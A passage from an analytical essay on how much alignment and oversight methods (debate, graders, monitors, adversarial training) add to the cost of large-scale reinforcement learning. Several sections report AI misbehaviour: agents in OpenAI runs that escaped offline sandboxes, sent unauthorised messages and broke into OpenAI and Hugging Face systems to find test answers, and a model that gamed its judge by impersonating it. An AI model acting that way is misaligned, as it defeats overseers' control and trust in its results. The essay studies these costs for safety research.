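They also found that training methods have different performance ceilings, so a method that leads in a small experiment can fall behind in a long training run. Some changes, such as reordering the problems, mostly affect how fast the model approaches its ceiling. Others move the ceiling, as when calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

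The curve shows when further RL would add almost nothing to a single run, but it doesn't imply that RL's share of training spending must level off across the industry. In these experiments, more RL meant going over the same problems again. A developer can move to a higher curve by buying new problems or by starting from a larger model, which had a higher ceiling in the study.

The study also covers only tasks with checkable answers, almost all of them in mathematics. It did not vary the amount of pretraining, so it can't show whether additional compute would help more in pretraining.

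### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both. They used chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn to play reasonably well, which made it practical to train many of them. The models first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then learned from examples that spelled out several possible continuations before choosing one. In the RL stage, they solved puzzles and received a reward only if every move was correct.

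The team ran RL on copies of models saved at different points in pretraining, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. This showed which split between pretraining and RL gave the best result for a given total amount of training.

At small budgets, it was best to put nearly everything into pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak starting model. As the budget grew, extra pretraining brought smaller gains, and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

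That result is for the model's first answer to each puzzle. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL helped much less. For the larger models, it made almost no difference and sometimes slightly worsened the result, while more pretraining often helped. The best share of RL therefore depends on how people will use the model, because a product that gives one answer benefits more from RL than a system that can generate many answers and check them.

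The study also found that, over the range tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same amount to the score. (This is compatible with Khatri and colleagues' curve, which is nearly straight in its middle stretch when compute is on a logarithmic scale.) That amount rose by a roughly constant step with each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens. The team saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model that it trained on 10–200 billion tokens of mathematical text. So more pretraining makes each later unit of RL more productive, even though the two stages compete for money.

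But the models in the chess experiments were tiny, and the largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/17,000 of Olmo 3's main pretraining run. The comparison also held model size fixed as the budget grew. A company with more money can train a larger model, which might make pretraining the better use of that money again.

Shen and colleagues also measure training in FLOP, not money. If a FLOP of RL costs 2.3 times as much as a FLOP in the rest of training, then RL that uses 32% of the FLOP accounts for 52% of the cost. A developer with a fixed budget would then do best with less RL than the study suggests.

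### When RL's best share falls again

A third study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about large budgets. It replaces the language model with a network simple enough to describe with equations. In pretraining, the network learns from unlabelled data which features carry useful information. In fine-tuning, it makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and gets a label for each, though some labels are wrong. In RL, it makes the same kind of decisions but gets a reward only if the whole series is correct.

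The equations show why RL is a poor way to begin. A network that guesses at random gets six decisions in a row right only once in 64 attempts, so it rarely receives any reward to learn from. Once it is right 90% of the time on each decision, it succeeds in about 53% of attempts. Fine-tuning gets the network past this slow start because the network learns from every label. Similarly, a real language model with a billion parameters improved faster under RL on school maths problems if it had been fine-tuned first.

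They then calculated the best division of compute among the three stages. Pretraining received the largest share. RL's best share first rose with the total budget and then fell. Longer fine-tuning gets RL started and also improves its final accuracy, so for a given amount of pretraining, a larger budget favoured fine-tuning over RL. But less reliable labels made it worth moving compute into RL.

Shen and colleagues couldn't have seen this decline in their chess experiments, because they used one fixed fine-tuning recipe throughout. The experiments may also have covered only the range in which RL's share is still rising. In both studies, a better pretrained model makes it worthwhile to put more of the remaining budget into RL.

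The sizes of the shares are not a reliable guide for training a language model. Each stage of the analytical model is a single-layer network, and the features from pretraining stay frozen afterwards, whereas developers normally keep adjusting the whole model. The calculation also assumes that pretraining takes 1,000 updates, each on the entire dataset, which is probably a major reason it is the most expensive stage.

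The fall in RL's share is even less certain, because Patel and colleagues count the compute used in fine-tuning but not the cost of getting the labels. To label a 93-minute software task, a person would have to work through it step by step, while RL needs only a way to check whether the finished program works. A developer who had to pay for those labels would switch to RL sooner and might never find it worthwhile to switch back.

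## Does costly reinforcement learning separate the proposals again?

Reinforcement learning can take most of a training budget without creating a cost difference between alignment methods. If two teams do the same amount of RL on coding tasks, that cost cancels out when their methods are compared, as the cost of pretraining does. RL creates a difference only if one method makes it more expensive, for example by having a large model grade every rollout.

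### Adding RL to the formula

Let R be what a team's capability RL would cost with no alignment method in use, and m_i the factor by which method i multiplies that cost. P is still the cost of pretraining, and A_i now covers only the costs of the method that stay the same however much capability RL the team does. The total is

P + m_i × R + A_i

Costs in m_i are multiplicative, and costs in A_i are additive. The table sets P to 100 and compares one method of each kind with a rival who uses neither and pays P + R.

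| Capability RL (R) | Rival's total | Extra cost if the method doubles RL (m = 2, A = 0) | Extra cost if the method adds 5 units (m = 1, A = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 500 | 80% | 1% |

The method that doubles the RL and the method that adds a fixed 5 units cost the same when R is 5, but when R is 400, the first adds 400 units and the second still adds 5. More RL therefore widens the gaps between methods with different values of m, while the gaps between purely additive methods shrink as a share of total cost.

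The extra cost of a multiplicative method can't exceed m − 1, or 100% in this example, because the method multiplies only the cost of RL. A team that downloads a free base model comes close to that limit. It pays nothing for P, so doubling the cost of its RL doubles nearly everything it spends.

### The cost of a rollout token

To estimate m, we need to know how much compute an ordinary RL token takes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, calculated this to compare RL with further training on text at equal compute. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes 6, as in pretraining. To keep the trained model from drifting too far from the starting model, some RL methods also run a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, over every rollout, which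 takes another 2 operations per parameter for each token.

For N problems with r rollouts each and L tokens per rollout, the total number of operations is

(8 + 2γ) × parameters × N × r × L

where γ is 1 if there is a reference model and 0 if there isn't. An RL token therefore costs 4/3 as much as a pretraining token, or 5/3 with a reference model. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that process a given token count. The model in *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them at a time.

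If a team adds a grader as large as the model it is training, reading the rollout takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, which raises the total from 8 to 10 and makes m 1.25. If the grader also writes as many tokens of reasoning as it reads, m is 1.5. InstructGPT's grader had about a thirtieth as many parameters as the model it graded, so by the same count its m was only about 1.01.

A second debater doubles the amount of text. Because the two debaters are copies of one model, developers can train on the whole debate as a single transcript, so m equals 2. A judge as large as the debaters has to read both sides, which raises m to 2.5. Hubinger's version would cost more, because each debater can also question earlier versions of its opponent and inspect their internals.

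The compute needed to consult an overseer at every step depends on how much the overseer has to reread. The median software task in Microsoft AI's training run had 249 rounds of action and response. If the overseer is as large as the model and keeps its intermediate results from one round to the next, it reads each token once, and m is 1.25 again. If it starts from the beginning every time, it reads the first round 249 times, the second 248 times, and so on, for an average of 125 times per token, and m is about 32.

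Many of the 2020 proposals call for a model-assisted person instead of a single grader. If the person consults the model five times about each rollout, and each time the model reads the rollout and writes a response of the same length, m is 3.5, not counting the person's time.

| What the method adds to ordinary RL | Operations per parameter for each original rollout token | m | Extra total cost when P and R are both 100 |
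|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 0% |
| A grader that reads the rollout | 10 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| A grader that also writes as much as it reads | 12 | 1.5 | 25% |
| A second debater | 16 | 2 | 50% |
| A second debater and a judge | 20 | 2.5 | 75% |
| A person who consults the model five times | 28 | 3.5 | 125% |
| An overseer that rereads everything at each of 249 steps | 258 | 32 | About 1,560% |

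Counting operations can mislead, because chips generate text much less efficiently than they read it. An overseer's chip time therefore depends more on how much it writes than on how much it reads. In the main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generating rollouts took 770 seconds of a typical 889-second step for the larger model. A grader of the same size that wrote as much as the model would need roughly another 770 seconds, so its m would be about 1.9 in chip time instead of 1.5. If a grader only read the rollouts and ran as efficiently as the updates did, it would add at most 40 seconds, and its m would be less than 1.05.

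An extra model also needs chips to hold it in memory, even when it does little computation. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes training software agents with 27 billion parameters. RL used 32 devices to update the model and 32 to generate rollouts. A later stage also used 16 separate devices to run a frozen reference model over the rollouts, a quarter as many as RL had used. That ratio matches the operation count for a grader that only reads, but the number of devices doesn't show how busy they were.

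All these estimates assume that the model learns as much from each rollout as it did before. With a less reliable grader, the same result would take more rollouts and m would rise in proportion, though a better grader could lower it. When Zhang and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic word problems, rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers improved first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than any in training. It also made the models less likely to reach a right answer by invalid reasoning. Their grader took almost no compute because it was a program that compared each step with a known solution, which few real tasks have.

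### Which proposals make RL more expensive?

The table sorts the eleven proposals by how their costs would change if a team did more capability RL, though some of them involve none. Hubinger didn't divide the proposals into additive and multiplicative ones.

| Type | Proposal | Costs that grow with RL | Costs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Almost none | Human answers, imitation training, inspections |
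| Additive | Microscope AI | None, because it uses no RL | Working out what the predictor has learned |
| Additive | STEM AI | Few, because programs can check many STEM answers | A separate pretraining run, inspections |
| Multiplicative | Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | An assisted person's score for every action | Few |
| Multiplicative | Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | Grading by a reward model, oversight by an assisted person | Some of the human feedback |
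| Multiplicative | Debate with transparency tools | The second debater, the judge | Building the tools |
| Mixed | RL with transparency tools | Running the other agents in the environment | Building the environment, inspecting the agent |
| Mixed | Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Oversight, if it has to cover capability RL | Human answers, imitation training |
| Mixed | Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | Grading by a reward model | Inspections, some of the human feedback |
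| Mixed | Amplification with auxiliary RL | An assisted person's part in every rollout, oversight | Imitation training |
| Mixed | Amplification alongside RL | Oversight of the agent, teaching the question-answerer to predict it | Imitation training |

Intermittent oversight counts as additive because the assisted person inspects the model whenever its imitation target changes, and that schedule doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. If a team also inspected the model every few days during a long RL run, its oversight work would grow with the length of the run, but it would still be far less than the work of grading every rollout.

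The multiplicative proposals make oversight part of the reward, so every rollout needs some oversight. Hubinger mentions that approval-based amplification can save some of this work. Since a safety check is a kind of approval, the assisted person can give a single score for both how good an action is and how safe it looks.

For the mixed proposals, m depends on the details. Suppose RL with transparency tools uses a simulated world with three other agents, each as large as the one in training, that developers run but don't train. Generating their actions alone would make m 1.75. Narrow reward modelling could have an m close to 1 if its reward model were as small as InstructGPT's. Amplification with auxiliary RL could be very expensive for long tasks, because the assisted person acts in the environment and the model only advises. In a software task with 249 rounds, a person, or a model standing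 in for one, would have to take part in every round.

Amplification alongside RL could become mostly additive if the team trained the question-answerer to predict the agent only after the agent had finished RL. But the overseer relies on the question-answerer to understand what the agent is doing, so the overseer would lack that help during RL.

### The escape clause after large-scale RL

In 2020, Hubinger wrote that the lower cost of language modelling wouldn't matter if powerful AI turned out to need RL. Since o1, developers have relied on large-scale RL to build the strongest models.

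A proposal that relies on imitation alone has an m of zero. With P and R both 100 and an additive cost of 5, its total is 105, compared with 200 for a rival that does capability RL, so it easily passes a test of training cost. Its model will probably be weaker than the rival's, but that is a matter of performance competitiveness. Several of the paper's cost judgements relied on the difference in training cost between imitation and RL. The choice between the two methods now matters more for how capable the finished systems would be.

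Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, is a recent example of gains from additional RL compute. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its RL ran on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts. Scores kept rising as RL compute increased, with no sign of levelling off. If all the chips ran throughout, the RL used about 7 million GPU-hours, or roughly four minutes of chip time per rollout. At that scale, an oversight method with an m of 1.25 would add almost 1.8 million GPU-hours.

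A controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests why imitation isn't enough. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems of 2–10 steps, then divided a fixed amount of compute between imitation (here, learning to predict worked solutions) and RL, both on problems of 11–14 steps. Spending 80% of the compute on imitation gave the best first-attempt accuracy on new problems of that length, but spending 80% on RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems of 15–20 steps, longer than any it was trained on. The experiment is tiny, but it fits the view that imitation works well where good examples exist and RL helps a model go beyond them.

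Hubinger's alternative was for a model to learn by imitation how to pursue goals. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is a modern version of this. It can help a developer who is behind catch up cheaply, but the leading developer has no stronger model to imitate.

If the leading team and its rivals all need RL, R cancels, leaving a cost difference of (m − 1) × R. That difference is large only if the costly oversight has to cover most of the RL and the leading team has to pay for most of the RL itself. There are good reasons to doubt both conditions.

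### How much of the RL needs costly oversight?

If only a fraction f of the RL needs the more expensive treatment, the total is

P + [1 + f × (m_i − 1)] × R + A_i

With m at 2 and P at 100, the extra cost compared with an ordinary rival is as follows.

| Capability RL (R) | All of it needs oversight (f = 1) | Half of it (f = 0.5) | A tenth of it (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
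| 100 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 400 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

A low f is plausible because much capability RL uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A team could use a cheap grader for those tasks and hold debates only about the rest. With R at 100 and f at 0.1, a method that doubles the cost of the RL it is used for adds only 5% to the total.

Lambert's account of RL at large companies suggests that competitors also need expensive graders for some of those remaining tasks. If a rival already pays for a large grader to get better essays or business reports, that part of m isn't a cost of alignment. A safe team that uses the same grader to check for dishonesty as well adds only the cost of the extra instructions and any extra reasoning.

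A team can also lower f by sampling. If the overseer reads a random tenth of the rollouts and the penalty for misbehaviour is ten times as large, the model loses as much reward for misbehaving, on average, as it would if the overseer read everything. But the training signal is noisier, and the overseer misses nine out of ten cases of any rare but serious behaviour. Sampling therefore works better for discouraging common faults than for catching a single break-in.

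### Can teams share the RL as well?

Many models can be trained from one that has already had RL, just as many can be trained from one base. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company trained from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had already had extensive RL on coding tasks. Cognition didn't have to repeat that RL. Its own RL raised the score on the company's FrontierCode benchmark from 44.2% to 50.0% and added 5–6 points on many other tests.

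Teams that build on the same model in this way share most of R as well as P. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and capability RL costs another 100, of which 80 went into the model that both teams start from. If a tenth of the remaining 20 units needs oversight that doubles its cost, the safe team pays 2 units more than its rival, which is 1% of the 200-unit total.

The sunk-cost objection applies here too. If the shared model was free, each team spends only the 20 units on RL, and the extra 2 units are 10% of that. But the difference is still only 2 units, which would matter only if the lead were very small.

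Some of the cost of grading is also a one-time expense. For SWE-2, Cognition tripled its number of training environments and used earlier versions of the model to make its graders harder to fool. It can reuse the environments and the graders for the next model.

Developers can also share RL by distilling several specialists into one model, the method that spread in 2026. In on-policy distillation, the final model generates attempts, and a frozen specialist computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

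The number of specialists varies a lot. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports training only two, one for reasoning and one for acting as an agent, partly to limit training cost.

Merging needs no grader, because the specialist's probabilities replace the reward. *Motif 3* (2026) reports merging seven specialists with grading switched off entirely and only one attempt generated per problem. By the same count as before, each token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate, 2 for a specialist of the same size to process and 6 to learn from. Merging therefore takes at least as much compute per token as RL with a reference model, but RL usually needs a group of attempts at each problem.

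The specialists do take up hardware during merging. In *One to More, More to One*, each of the three specialists used 16 devices, and the merging stage, including the reference model, used 128 in total, twice as many as RL. But the compute needed for merging depends on the number of specialists and the length of the stage, not on how much RL each specialist had.

This can turn a multiplicative alignment cost into an additive one. For Beam, Reflection trained an "agentic expert" with a lot of RL on coding and other long tasks, trained a separate "alignment expert", and merged the two by distillation. Suppose another team did the same, with 100 units of RL for the capability specialist and 5 for the alignment specialist. If it used debate for all the RL, with an m of 2, it would need 105 extra units. If it used debate only to train the alignment specialist, it would need 5 extra units, even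 if the capability specialist had ten times as much RL.

Beam's alignment results show that a merged model can learn at least some safe behaviour. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models that Reflection considered the best trade-offs, and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures don't show whether it would cheat on a long task.

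### Is it too late to align a model after its RL?

Both ways of saving money assume that capability RL can go ahead without costly oversight, and that developers can correct any bad habits later. Merging specialists may pass those habits on. *Motif 3* and *One to More, More to One* sent each attempt to the specialist for its subject. If a coding specialist has learned to cheat on its tests, the final model learns to imitate the cheating, and an alignment specialist that never reads coding attempts can't correct it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* points out that developers have to decide which specialist applies, how much weight it gets and what to do when specialists conflict.

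An older reason to oversee the RL itself is Hubinger's warning that if oversight begins only after a period of training, the model may already be deceptive and able to hide it. He thought catching deception in an RL agent would probably require checks during training, although his own version of RL with transparency tools left inspection until the end.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 gave this argument some practical support. In May and June, the company began RL runs for several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to exchange messages through a software-package server and to reach the internet. In July, during tests of hacking ability, agents running mainly on one of these models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging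 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many were looking for the answers to their test problems.

OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the runs that produced the model. The RL had reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the July tests. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during a run.

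This evidence weakens the case for a low f, because a model can still learn to cheat on a task with a checkable result. One agent had to recreate a piece of software. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface to get the original program, submitted a copy and received a high reward. A grader that checked only the result would see working software, so finding the problem meant looking at how the agent had done the task.

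In amplification alongside RL, the RL agent's alignment still matters even though developers never release the agent, because some of the harm can happen before training ends. Hubinger pointed out that a capable, deceptive agent could break out of its sandbox during training, or choose its actions to influence what the question-answerer learned. Aligning or discarding the agent afterwards would be too late to prevent either.

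But some safeguards add nothing to the cost of training. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise its infrastructure, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. The result comes from this hacking evaluation, though, so it doesn't show that the same instructions would still work throughout an RL run that kept rewarding the model for getting around them.

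OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison between aligning a model during RL and aligning an otherwise identical one afterwards, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the timing matters. Doing all the safety training before RL doesn't look like an easy solution either, since the company's trial of alignment midtraining found no significant average benefit in tests where the model had to act over several steps.

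OpenAI nevertheless changed its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it announced that it was applying its core alignment techniques "across more stages of the training process" in RL runs on its most capable models. It was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across tasks and environments, training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and trying to stop them from exploiting weak graders. Eight days later, OpenAI added that it was using more graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for asking for clarification or stopping safely when the task is broken.

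Some of these measures are additive. OpenAI is building environments that train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions on long tasks. It can build each environment once and do a fixed amount of RL in it. But a reward model that checks for unsafe behaviour across all tasks, or a grader that examines how the work was done, has to process the rollouts from capability RL, so its cost grows with R. The cost of monitoring also grows with R. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

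Tasks that use tools probably also account for most of the RL compute, because they take so long. If a team ran equal numbers of software and mathematics tasks at Microsoft AI's median lengths of 93 and 7 minutes, and compute were proportional to time, the software tasks would take 93% of the compute. A team that had to oversee only the software tasks would have an f of 0.93. With P and R both 100, a grader as large as the model would add about 12% to the total cost if it only read the rollouts, and a method that doubled the cost of RL on those tasks would add about 47%.

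## What do the oversight methods cost when they are run on current models?

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's reasoning and actions.

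A monitor as large as the model would do about as much arithmetic to read the tokens as the model did to generate them, so its overhead would be about 100%. OpenAI's system probably has a lower overhead because the investigators read only what the detectors flag.

The 20% is a share of the compute used to generate text, so the effect on a whole RL run depends on how much of the run is generation. By operation count, generation is a quarter of ordinary RL (2 of 8 operations per parameter), so monitoring adds 5%. Generation can take up a much larger share of chip time. It took 87% of a typical RL step in the training of *CantoneseLLM v2*, and at that share monitoring would add 17%. OpenAI hasn't said how widely its overhead varies, so the table also shows the results for overheads of 10% and 40%.

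| Generation's share of the RL run | Increase if monitoring costs 10% of inference | If it costs 20% | If it costs 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 87% | 9% | 17% | 35% |

OpenAI pays for chips rather than operations, so the bottom row is probably closer to its costs. If pretraining and capability RL cost the same, a 17% increase in the cost of RL raises their combined cost by about 9%.

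The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers and hasn't said what share of its compute it monitors. The 20% estimate leaves out OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training while it extended the system.

### Replacing the human judge

Unlike monitoring, debate and similar methods determine the reward used in training. In 2020, Hubinger considered the need for a human judge a disadvantage of debate. At the scale of current RL, human judges could cost more than the training itself.

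Beam's RL run generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If people spent five minutes checking each one, they would need 8.3 million hours, or about 52,000 people working full time for those four weeks. At $20 an hour, that labor would cost $167 million, compared with $35 million for the run's roughly 7 million GPU-hours at $5 each. Five minutes would also be far too short to check a software task with hundreds of steps.

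Developers can instead have a model do the grading, in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A grader as large as Beam that read every rollout and wrote an equal amount of text would increase the training operations by about half. This would cost roughly $17 million if the grader ran as efficiently as the rest of the training, about a tenth of the cost of the human judges. A smaller grader would be cheaper.

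In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call it "hopelessly impractical" to get fast human judgements on attempts that run to millions of tokens. They expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the rules. Most of that work doesn't grow with the number of rollouts, so human labour becomes largely an additive cost.

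Another advantage of model graders is that they can grade answers as the model in training produces them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that developers usually collect human labels separately from training. This causes delays, and by the time the labels arrive, the model may no longer give the kind of answers that people labelled.

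A model in training can learn to fool a model judge. Debate is one way to prevent this, but it takes more compute.

### Training with debate

In the research paper that goes with the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

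In the RLAIF run, the model wrote a solution and the judge graded it. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though the reward kept rising. The model had learned tricks such as inserting fake comments from the judge. By 30% through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic about 90% of the time.

In the debate run, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge believed the solution less. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training graded against the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate's stability is probably more useful than the extra two points, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

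Kenton and colleagues say that debate takes more compute but don't say how much more. A reader can estimate the difference from their design. Half of each training batch trains the solver, using several sampled solutions and one critique of each. The other half trains the critic, using one sampled solution and several critiques of it.

Suppose critiques are as long as solutions, counting the hidden reasoning behind both. A solution used for training takes 8 operations per parameter for each token, and its critique takes 2 because the model only generates it. The other half of the batch has a matching critique that is used for training, which takes another 8. The total is 18, compared with 8 for RL without a critic.

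The judge also votes eight times on each exchange, and the solver's reward is its share of the votes. Google hasn't published the sizes of these models. If the judge is a quarter of the solver's size and each vote is as long as a solution, the eight votes add 4 operations.

| Training method | Solver and critic | Judge | Total | Compared with a program as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the answer | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
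| RLAIF | 8 | 4 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Debate with one critique | 18 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
| Debate with a critique and a reply | 30 | 12 | 42 | 5.25 |

On these assumptions, debate takes about 2.2 times as much compute as RLAIF for the same number of training solutions. Debate may also need more solutions. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and the model took more steps to reach its peak. If progress slowed in proportion to the learning rate, debate would take nearly nine times as much compute as RLAIF. That figure is pessimistic, and better tuning might lower it, but counting the operations in a single debate leaves out the compute for any extra solutions.

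Using a weaker judge doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of operations. One weaker judge couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. To nearly match the accuracy of the standard judge with one critique, it needed an extra round in which the solver replied to the critic. Even without counting the weaker judge's operations, the longer debate would take 30, compared with 26 for the shorter debate and the standard judge combined.

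As with other graders, part of this cost cancels out in a comparison with rivals if they also need debate to stop their models from fooling a judge. Debate also doesn't make the finished model more expensive to use, because Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first answer after training.

The evidence for these benefits is still narrow because the experiment covers only mathematics. Without a limit of 150 words or fewer, the critic could win with long, emphatic attacks. Persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to detect on tasks that have no clear answer.

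### Can debate be cheaper?

Using a critic without training it saves compute. Elasky and colleagues tested this approach for labeling answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answers, either after a debate or after the stronger model had defended its answer unopposed. The researchers scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

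Debate raised the score by 14–16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It had no detectable effect for the other two pairs. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In a smaller test on programming problems, adding a second defence to the format without a critic doubled its compute but didn't close the gap.

An untrained critic as large as the solver takes 2 operations per parameter to read each token and 2 to write one. This would bring the total for solver and critic to about 12 operations per parameter, compared with 18 when the critic is trained too. But this saving may not carry over to training, because the solver can adapt to a critic that never changes. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic worked no better than having no critic.

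Developers could also spend the money on a better judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced a 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter one, the judge's score without a critic rose from 69 to 81, and debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.

Model judges may also benefit less from debate than people do. For the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a related problem in its title. If that result holds widely, replacing human judges with models saves money but loses some of the benefit of debate.

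*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports GPU times for a cooperative kind of debate, in which copies of a model discuss a problem and then learn from the majority's answer. This took 0.73–1.68 GPU-hours and improved every model tested. A simpler method, which learns from majority votes without discussion, took 0.075–0.58 GPU-hours, and its results ranged from a 0.6% loss to a 13.6% gain. An RL version without discussion took 2.2–7.7 GPU-hours, and its results ranged from a 26.4% loss to an 18% gain. Adding discussion can therefore add less GPU time than switching to RL. These runs were tiny, though, and had no judge for the models to fool.

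### Training with critiques

The current methods closest to recursive reward modelling use models to write critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises each answer from a stronger model, which then revises the answer. The method keeps the critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.

If the revision is as long as the first answer, the strong model does about 4 extra operations per parameter for each token, 2 to read the first answer and 2 to write the second. That adds about 50% to the 8 operations in ordinary RL, not counting the weak critic and the checks. Each useful critique takes even more compute, because the program discards the other critiques only after doing all this work on them.

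*Critique-RL* (2025) trains the critic itself, in two stages of RL. The trained critic also works on unfamiliar tasks, so developers could train it once and reuse it. That makes training an additive cost, though each use still takes compute. The paper reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, the critic raised the best achievable score and used inference compute more efficiently than the alternatives.

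*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) adds critiques of critiques, on the theory that each is easier to judge than the thing it criticises. Its experiments, with both people and models, support this. But compute rises quickly if each critic has to read everything that came before. With three levels of critique, each as long as the original answer, the critics would add 4, 6 and 8 operations per parameter, bringing the total to 26, or 3.25 times the 8 that ordinary RL uses.

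### Adversarial training

Latent adversarial training is a simpler method related to relaxed adversarial training, and it uses an automatic search instead of an overseer. The search looks for small changes to the model's internal activity that would make it misbehave, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite them.

The search for harmful changes accounts for most of the extra compute. According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), each search step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so T steps take 2T passes. The paper's method finds K harmful changes in one search, or one for every 2T/K passes. With ten steps and five changes, that is 4 passes per change instead of 20. The whole search still takes 20 passes, so the method saves compute only if training needs several changes.

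*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the compute used in a whole training step. Its method takes about two forward and two backward passes. Latent adversarial training uses about 5.5 times as much compute, which implies about 11 passes in each direction, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning.

An elevenfold increase matters little for a short stage of safety training. A stage that normally takes 1.3 GPU-hours would take about 15. But if developers had to protect the model in the same way at every update in capability RL, the learning part would rise from 6 operations to 66, and the whole run would take 8.5 times as many operations. Chip time would increase less, because learning accounts for a much smaller share of the time than of the operations. With the step times from *CantoneseLLM v2*, the run would take about 2.3 times as long.

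In other settings too, measured times can be lower than operation counts suggest. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used adversarial training to improve the reliability of models that handle images and text. One search step increased the number of operations by about 66%, but training time rose much less.

Searches that use less compute may also give weaker protection. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested defences against an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to the prompt. On one task with very short prompts, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against ordinary latent adversarial training and 52% against the paper's lower-compute method. The strongest defence on that task was training directly on text that the attack had generated. The project took about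 800 GPU-hours, so it is weak evidence of how much compute it would take to protect the largest models.

### When the cost is lost performance

A safety method can use very little training compute and still make the model worse. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Tax* by fine-tuning s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests.

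The comparison uses two datasets: DirectRefusal, which gives a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers | GPU-hours of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
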